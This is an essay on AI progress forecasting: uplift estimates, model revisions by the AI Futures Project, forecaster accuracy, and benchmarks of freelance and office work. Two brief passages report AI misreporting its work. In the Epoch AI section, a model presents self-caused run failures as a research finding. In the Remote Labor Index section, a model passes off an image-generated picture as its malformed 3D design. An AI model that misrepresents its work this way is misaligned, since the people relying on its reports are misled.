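The third input, the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, hardly matters. Changing it from 20 to 32, the median-case value in the group's full model, adds only three and a half months at Kokotajlo's settings. Present uplift matters most, because published measurements range from barely above 1 to about 4. At a five-month doubling time, lowering the estimate of present uplift from 4 to 1.2 adds almost 20 months to the wait, and lowering it from 1.2 to 1.04 adds another year. The doubling time matters second most, because the wait is proportional to it.

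The same inputs give very different forecasts for the near future. If uplift started at 2 in August 2026 and its excess over 1 doubled every five months, it would be about 10 by the end of 2027. If it started at 1.2 and the excess doubled at the same rate, it would be less than 3. A forecaster could therefore learn a lot about when the automated coder will arrive from one good measurement of uplift in 2027.

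### How much faster engineers work

METR has produced the most careful measurements of uplift. In its first experiment, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had helped, and overestimated its effect by an average of 40 percentage points.

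METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new recruits, equivalent to working 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals included zero effect.

These figures are probably too low. Developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part, and between 30 and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off more people. The results also describe open-source work with the tools of late 2025, but the model requires a figure for the uplift at a leading AI company in August 2026.

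Surveys give higher numbers. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their work between February and April 2026. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may not have needed one. Respondents probably also overstate value. METR examined seven who claimed at least a tenfold gain on more than one question. It could check the public work of two, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

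The workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and would multiply it by 2.5 in March 2027. The excess over 1 doubled in about seven months during the first year, but at the predicted rate would take about 21 months to double in the second. If it doubled every five months, they should have predicted about 6.3 for 2027. Their lower forecast is only weak evidence against the model, because people are often bad at predicting exponential growth, but the people closest to these tools didn't seem to expect growth nearly as fast as the model's.

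Anthropic's staff surveys suggest the opposite. Reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was ahead of the company's long-term trend. He then settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

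A constant exaggeration wouldn't affect the doubling time, but the exaggeration may be growing. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff count the time AI saves on everything they now do, including work they would have skipped without it. As AI makes more of this optional work quick to do, reported uplift would grow faster than real uplift. The surveys also varied in size, from fewer than 20 people for two of Anthropic's models to 130 for Mythos.

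Given this evidence, a forecaster might reasonably put coding uplift in August 2026 between 1.5 and 3, and the doubling time between five and seven months. The automated coder would then arrive about 16 to 37 months later, between the end of 2027 and the autumn of 2029. METR's November finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled favours the earlier part of this range. However, METR reported that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

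### How much of the research AI does

Uplift is hard to measure partly because nobody can observe how fast the same people would have worked without AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research and development AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. It is the source of the estimate that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, which calls for caution because it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

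The share can't simply replace uplift in the model. If Claude's 26% took people no time and they did the remaining 74% at their old speed, the work would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower if checking Claude's work takes a lot of time.

The share's growth is more striking. A straight line in log-odds through the figures for March (1%) and August (26%) reaches 92% in January 2027. Two points are far too few to make this extrapolation trustworthy, but the prediction is unusually easy to check. If the share is still below 50% early in 2027, the summer's pace will not have lasted.

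There is less evidence about research taste, which matters more once coding is automated. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Choosing one good step is much easier than planning a year of research, but the result suggests taste is improving alongside coding.

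Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

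A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The term covered AI helping scientists design, train and debug new models, so his statement may be compatible with the October report. If the two conflict, the report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements. It doesn't refute the AI Futures Project's forecast, which is about whichever company is ahead.

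FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, notes that DeepMind says it has not reached its own thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research. FutureSearch estimates about a 31% chance that DeepMind will report crossing one before the end of 2027. This estimate is more useful for planning than a date for superintelligence, although the outcome also depends on what DeepMind chooses to report.

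### New evidence or a new model

The AI Futures Project revised its dates several times between 2025 and 2026, for quite different reasons. Its December 2025 model put the superhuman coder five years later than the AI 2027 model did with its faster curve, and a little over three years later than the AI 2027 model did with its exponential curve. The group divided the five-year change roughly as follows.

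| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| Other inputs, mostly about the growth of time horizons | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this revision came from a measured shortfall, which was in time horizons at 80% success. The revision gave forecasters who had never used the AI 2027 model almost no reason to change their predictions of 2026 benchmark scores. Those who had borrowed the model's estimates of how much AI would speed up research in 2026 should have lowered those estimates, since its authors no longer believed them.

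The April 2026 revision had more to do with evidence. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and METR had released its improved measurements. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In December he had thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two, so the new results went against his expectations.

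Even this revision involved judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automation sooner than it did, so its new date already includes their opinion.

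In August 2026 the dates moved only slightly earlier, but the method changed substantially. The group now combined three estimates of when the automated coder would arrive, based on coding uplift, time horizons and the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo about the same date, which made him more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for each method himself. The group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced its choices, although it tried to make them before looking at the results.

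Before using a revised date, a forecaster can check what date the old model would give with the new data. If that date moves just as much, the revision reflects evidence, which may also bear on next year's capabilities. If it doesn't move, the authors have changed their theory, and she should judge their reasons.

### Using a scenario as a measuring stick

AI 2027 is mainly a story, and its date didn't come from the model published with it. Lifland says the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time the numerical forecasts were ready, moving the events by a year or two would have taken too much rewriting. The authors also included many details they considered individually unlikely.

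Choosing the most likely event at every step would have left out events that are unlikely in any given month but more likely than not to happen over a longer period. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month, which has about a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. A scenario can therefore be a reasonable guess about the overall course of events even if it is neither the most likely sequence nor a median forecast.

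The scenario's detail makes it easy to compare with reality. For each quantity, the group estimates how far the world has moved along the scenario's path. If a quantity reaches a given level 12 months after publication in the scenario but takes 16 months in reality, it is moving at 75% of the predicted pace. In August 2026, the group's combined estimate was 70 to 90% of the predicted pace, depending on which quantities it included and how it averaged them.

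In the scenario, AI is close to fully automating coding by early 2027, about 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 months by the measured pace moves that date to March 2027 at a pace of 90%, October 2027 at 70%, and March 2028 at 60%. This method assumes that the world will keep following the scenario at the same relative speed, even when the scenario speeds up sharply.

A pace of 75% may also sound closer to the scenario than it is. Suppose a quantity in the scenario doubles every four months. After 16 months it should have grown 16-fold, but a world moving at 75% speed has reached only the 12-month level, which is eightfold growth. The shortfall would be greater on a steeper curve.

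The largest numerical miss was public attention to AI, which barely rose in the survey the group had chosen. AI's effect on research was also well behind the scenario's schedule, partly because the authors now think the effect was smaller in early 2025 than they had assumed. The Chinese government hadn't merged the country's AI projects as the scenario describes, and leading American companies had weaker security than it describes. The scenario was more accurate about the growth of AI coding in early 2026 and how far Chinese models trailed American ones.

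The choice of which items to average can move the date considerably. Suppose four measures of capability are at 90%, 90%, 80% and 80% of the predicted pace, and public attention is at 10%. The average of 70% puts full coding automation in October 2027. Leaving out public attention raises the average to 85% and moves the date to spring 2027. Kokotajlo agreed that the group perhaps should have left it out, since AI doesn't improve more slowly when the public ignores it. But a group that decides which items are relevant after seeing the results can easily end up with the answer it expected. A forecaster should look up the items closest to her question and ignore the average.

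### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has consistently assumed that AI will progress as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some authors had explicitly assumed there would be none. The dates it forecast before August 2026 may therefore not be fully comparable with later ones.

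Suppose there is a 50% chance of an automated coder by mid-2028 if nobody slows down, and a 10% chance if governments impose a long pause. If a forecaster thinks such a pause has a 20% chance of happening, her overall probability is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

A short delay by one company changes much less. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and other companies' work continue in the meantime.

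The same announcement could matter more for near-term forecasts, because Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. A forecaster predicting what the public will be able to use next spring should allow for the pause, even if she leaves her date for the automated coder unchanged.

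## How forecasts of recent AI progress turned out

Many forecasts of AI progress for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked, although it is too early to tell who was right about the date of AGI. The results show directly whether people who expect AGI soon, or who know a lot about AI, are better at predicting near-term capability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the first results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions between June and October 2022. The table also draws on AI Digest's survey about 2025 (analysed by Epoch AI), the monthly LEAP panel, and the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. The first four rows give the probability each group assigned to what happened, and the other rows give median forecasts.

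| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | MATH score as high as the actual one | Superforecasters 9.3%, experts 21.4% | Happened |
| 2022 tournament | MMLU score as high as the actual one | Superforecasters 7.2%, experts 25% | Happened |
| 2022 tournament | QuALITY score as high as the actual one | Superforecasters 20.1%, experts 43.5% | Happened |
| 2022 tournament | AI wins Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Happened |
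| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
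| AI Digest survey | Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem | 2054 | September 2026 |

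### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The biggest surprises were in AI. Language models did far better than either the superforecasters or the experts expected at competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and questions about long passages (QuALITY). AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given these four outcomes a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%.

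The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, the outcomes favour the experts' view, but probably only modestly, by a ratio much closer to 2.8 to 1, the geometric mean of the four ratios, than to their product of about 65 to 1. Multiplying the ratios would be right if the outcomes were independent, but all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models.

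The experts may not have been more accurate about AI because they knew more. People who expect a lot from technology will look well informed about AI in a period when it advances quickly. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, and there it made them less accurate. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

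Individual participants in the tournament did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. The choice of questions somewhat favored both rules, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Trend extrapolation is therefore a good default, but the tournament doesn't prove that it beats people at forecasting AI in particular.

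The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants who were accurate in the short run had distinctive views about the chance of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. But the test covered beliefs about risk, and someone can expect AGI by 2035 and think it will be perfectly safe, so the result doesn't show whether short-run accuracy helps identify whose AGI date to believe.

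The tournament's closest evidence about timelines comes from comparing AI experts with other participants. The experts generally gave somewhat earlier dates for benchmark abilities, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The domain experts also gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the superforecasters gave 1%. So the group that thought early AGI more likely was also less wrong about AI progress. However, this is a single comparison, and better knowledge of AI could explain both facts without either causing the other.

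### Who predicted 2025 best

The AI Digest survey allows a better test because it asked each of its hundreds of forecasters for an HLMI date. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than everyone else but were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others, where higher is better and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 39% of the time.

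One group predicted faster progress but was no more or less accurate, probably because higher forecasts helped on some questions and hurt on others. The median forecast was too low for Cybench and OSWorld, too high for SWE-bench Verified and nearly right for the other two benchmarks.

Some forecasters who expect AGI early did very well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, of 413 forecasters on the leaderboard, its own Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They beat most people on Cybench and on public concern about AI, and did worst on questions where they expected too much progress. But the report names only staff who agreed to be named, and they forecast AI for a living, so practice could explain their ranks as easily as their timelines do.

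The AI Futures Project also says it is naive to infer that the world is on track for HLMI in 2030 because the respondents, whose median HLMI date was 2030, were about right on benchmarks. People with later dates were about right too, so the results have a likelihood ratio near 1 and don't support either date over the other.

The accuracy of the median is also partly luck. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 while it was open. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 points above it among those who answered afterwards. The combined forecast of 40% was accurate because it mixed these two groups, and their errors can't be relied on to cancel so closely again.

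Out-of-date information caused some of the misses. The survey listed the best Cybench score as 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median forecast of 62% implies a gain of about 1.1 in log-odds from 35%. Adding the same gain to 45% gives 71%, so the wrong starting point explains about nine of the 20 points by which forecasters fell short.

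Revenue forecasts were further off, for a similar reason. Respondents saw a current figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning about $6.4 billion a year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have taken $6.4 billion to $19.2 billion at most. It grew to $30.4 billion, about 4.8 times the corrected starting figure, so a more recent figure would have reduced the error but not removed it.

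Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 81% of the 684 usable ranges for the five benchmarks did contain it, compared with only 58% of the ranges for revenue. People who followed AI closely enough to answer a long survey seem to have judged the uncertainty of benchmark scores well, but they were overconfident about how fast companies would make money from AI.

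### The expert panel's low forecasts

LEAP's panelists are more varied than AI Digest's readers, and their forecasts were much lower. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. The best model reached 94% in September 2026.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 94% is from the corrected version of the test, and the flaws in the original may have made 75% impossible. But experts who predicted 75% presumably had a sound test in mind, so their forecast still looks several years too slow. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026, a level AI passed before the end of 2025.

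Experts' forecast for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, soon proved too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

A reader objected that the hard section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in six, so the jump could partly be luck. But Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025. If that came from a set of the same size, it means eight correct answers, and a model with a 20% chance on each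 problem would get at least eight less than 1% of the time.

The third comparison is the most instructive, because by then the panelists had ample evidence that their earlier forecasts were low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median forecast for the 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The experts' median implied a doubling about every seven months. That matched METR's original estimate of the long-run doubling time, but by then METR's estimate for the 50% horizon was 4.3 months. If the 80% horizon grew equally fast, it would reach nearly six hours by the end of the year, which is what Todd predicted.

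Todd adds that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, when the figure was 5.7%. He counts this as another underestimate, but the panelists had seen a starting figure of about 2% for late 2024. The researchers behind that starting figure later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If these numbers are comparable, the panel expected AI's share of work to double, but it rose by about two-fifths. In that case, the panelists underestimated how much people already used AI and overestimated how fast use would grow.

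Revenue grew faster than expected again in 2026. According to Todd, superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027 forecast annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Such comparisons depend on how revenue is counted. Axios reported in October 2026 that a widely quoted figure for OpenAI was $20 billion too high because it counted sales through partners in full.

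### Solving famous problems

The largest misses were in mathematics. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the seven Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI used AI to solve one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In November, a proof produced with AI settled another, the Riemann hypothesis.

LEAP's experts had also expected this to take much longer. LEAP (2025) asked 277 experts a similar question between 18 August and 15 September 2025, about a year before the Navier–Stokes result. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and a quarter gave less than 30%.

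These forecasts still left some probability for 2026. If the chance is the same every year, a median of 2054, forecast at the end of 2024, implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. A 60% chance by 2040 implies about 6% for the first year, and even an expert who gave 81% by 2040 would have given that year only about 10%. Forecasters' actual probabilities for these early periods were probably lower, since most people expected AI to improve and would have put more of their probability in later years. Todd gave a 7% chance for the whole period up to December 2027.

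A few people did foresee it. Todd mentions Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted this kind of progress in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt's prediction shows that somebody could hold this view before the results came in, without access to the proofs. But with enough public predictions about AI, some will be right by chance, so one correct call doesn't show that he has a better method than everyone else.

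The researchers got the order of events wrong as well as the dates. In the 2023 survey, they predicted such a proof only about three years after HLMI. AI has now produced the proofs, while people still do most of the world's work. One explanation is that HLMI is much closer than researchers thought. Another is that proving famous theorems takes less all-round ability than they assumed, perhaps because a computer can check a proof and an AI can make thousands of attempts. The second explanation must be at least partly right, since AI has advanced mathematics much more than it has changed most jobs.

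The AI Impacts surveys also covered easier milestones, but the accuracy of those forecasts is harder to judge. The 2023 forecast of at least even odds that AI could build a payment-processing website by 2028 will probably prove too slow, given the week-long software tasks that OpenAI's best model can now finish. But Grace and colleagues fitted each person's answers with a curve that starts at the survey date, so their method can't represent a belief that AI can already do a task. They also kept every task from the 2016 survey, whether or not they thought AI had achieved it. In October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, respondents were still estimating when AI would be able to write a good high-school history essay. A late date for such a task may reflect the survey's format more than what researchers expected.

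### Was almost everyone too slow?

Todd concludes from results like these that almost everyone underestimated AI over the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Readers who accept this conclusion will want to raise almost every forecast about AI, so the amount of evidence behind it matters.

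The questions provide far fewer independent tests than their number suggests. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon, the open problems and AI revenue all rose because the same few companies' models improved. If forecasters' errors on eight such questions have a correlation of 0.5, the eight are worth fewer than two independent questions under the formula for dependent opinions. In Todd's own formal forecasts, three results fell inside his intervals, and in the two misses progress was faster than he forecast. Five results would be a very small sample even if the questions were unrelated.

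All the results also come from one unusually fast period. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, and Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, which was reasonable. If progress had returned to its earlier pace, the same forecasts would have been too high. AI researchers have previously revised their forecasts toward later dates, as respondents in AI Impacts' later surveys did for 15 of the 18 tasks it asked about in 2016.

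How accurate forecasts look also depends on which questions are chosen. AI Digest fixed its questions before anyone knew the answers, and its median forecasts for the seven numerical ones were clearly too low on three, clearly too high on two and close on two. Some forecasts for FrontierMath were much too high. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) at one point had a median of 65.7% from 15 forecasters, and even the lower quartile, at 52%, was well above the actual 40.7%. Epoch AI's analyst had expected the score to clearly exceed 50%, and admits reading too much into o3.

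Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had grown 2.1% over the previous year, at the low end of the range for annual growth in the past two years. Raising every AI-related forecast because of the benchmark results would have made these economic forecasts less accurate.

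I think Todd is right about what AI can do and how much AI companies earn, at least for the large groups of experts, superforecasters and ordinary people whom LEAP surveyed. The ranking of these groups is less certain. LEAP's experts expected more progress than its superforecasters on most of the 2025 questions where they disagreed, but by spring 2026 the superforecasters expected slightly more progress on the time horizon. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than the experts did, so a reader who had learned to trust experts over superforecasters about AI would have relied on the group that expected slower progress.

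A sensible way to correct next year's forecasts is to start from the recent trend and go below it only for a specific reason. Raising them further because "people are always too slow" could easily go too far, since forecasters may already have raised their forecasts for the same reason. Todd, for example, had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

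### How far to move an AGI date

A forecaster who underestimated progress on benchmarks may also have predicted AGI too late, but how much to correct the AGI date depends on why AI beat the forecast. Suppose that at the end of 2024 a forecaster expected the best models to gain 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the pace before April 2024. She guessed that AGI would need 160 more points, so she expected it at the end of 2044. The models then gained 15 points a year, which put them 14 points ahead of her forecast by the end of 2026. The table shows what her new date should be under different assumptions.

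| What she now assumes | Points still needed | Points per year | New AGI date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old pace returns | 130 | 8 | Spring 2043 |
| The pace settles halfway between | 130 | 11.5 | Spring 2038 |
| The fast pace continues | 130 | 15 | Autumn 2035 |
| The fast pace continues, but AGI needs 80 points more than she thought | 210 | 15 | End of 2040 |

The extra progress brings her date forward by less than two years. The rest of the change, up to another seven and a half years, comes from expecting that pace to continue. Her past error shows only that the pace was high for two years, so she needs other evidence about whether it will continue, such as how much further companies can expand reinforcement learning. The last row applies if she decides that benchmarks have become easier to beat without a matching gain in general ability, as the results in mathematics suggest, and it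 reverses more than half of the correction.

Her remaining wait shrinks by a tenth to a half in the first three rows. Lifland's ten-year revision in 2022 shortened his expected wait by roughly a quarter, which is within that range.

The correction should be close to zero for two kinds of people. The first already expected the fast pace and learned little when it continued. The second, like Erdil, expects AGI to come late because of obstacles that benchmarks don't measure. Someone with this view could have predicted every score in the AI Digest survey correctly and still have a median of 2045. Evidence about the obstacles should change their mind, such as whether the revenue AI companies earn from each chip has started to rise.

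A large correction can also leave someone with a small probability. In 2022, the superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. If one of them now thinks the benchmark results were three times as probable if that happens as if it doesn't, that forecaster's estimate should rise to about 3%. The results may be among the most surprising in the tournament, but it would take four independent surprises of that size to bring the chance close to 50%.

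## Updating when progress is uneven

In November 2026 a forecaster could find good evidence for both fast and slow progress. Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed more than twice as many paid freelance projects to a professional standard as the version before it. The same month, Epoch AI tested that model and five others on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. US productivity was growing at an unremarkable rate. This is *uneven progress*, in which some abilities improve quickly while others, or practical use, improve slowly.

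### Freelance projects and office work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects, most of which freelancers on Upwork had already finished for paying clients. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans and data visualizations. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and three human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects for which most judges think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

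| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of this rise comes from giving the AI more time and better tools. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the first models had one hour per project and little relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI to criticise their drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an early round of these improvements, so they can't explain most of the increase. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 17.9% for Fable 5.1, so most of the rise since July came with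 a single release.

The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and is weighted heavily towards images, video and sound. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. Every brief is also complete, whereas much of an office worker's job is finding out what somebody wants. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even AI with very high scores would change jobs without eliminating them, because people would spend more time delegating and checking. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, already provides some evidence of such a change, finding that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours.

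Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the judging is reliable, because almost every project failed in that first round. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Agreement will be a more meaningful check now that the best model passes four projects in ten.

AI can't yet replace the human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's bathroom designs looked good only because GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed, and a judge had to open the file to notice.

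The results also mean that a forecaster can't convert a doubling of METR's time horizon into a gain on the Remote Labor Index. Models' success rates were no lower on projects that take people longer. Models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art projects that take people hours.

Epoch AI's own work is a harder test in some respects, because the tasks involve more context and judgement. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the criteria they would apply to an employee. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer, then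 presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, with the result given above.

This test has a built-in bias towards failure. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If they drop each task that AI masters, the remaining tasks will always look unsolved, so a forecaster should count the dropped tasks too.

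A score of 65% also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. Suppose a job has ten requirements, all of which must be met, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. At 65% per requirement, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99%, it succeeds 90% of the time. So steady improvement can produce almost no usable work for years and then a lot quickly, which is roughly what happened on the Remote Labor Index.

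### Guessing

The testing firm Artificial Analysis designed AA-Omniscience to find out what models do when they don't know something. The test consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which models have to answer from memory. A model can decline to answer, and the firm calculates what it calls a *hallucination rate*, roughly

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

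Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). In October 2026, it had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*).

The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and answers 59% of the rest wrongly is wrong on 5.9% of all questions. One that answers only 50% correctly and answers 11% of the rest wrongly is wrong on almost as many, 5.5%. The test also doesn't allow web searches, which would settle many of these questions in ordinary use.

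Large differences between companies suggest guessing depends heavily on how a company trains its models. If Google can cut its rate to 4%, the others could probably lower theirs if they made it a priority. A high rate is therefore a good reason to check a particular product's answers next year, but weak evidence that AGI is far away. People who use the newest models also describe other weaknesses. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick thought its remaining gaps had little to do with simple errors or hallucinations and were harder to describe.

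### Use, profits and productivity

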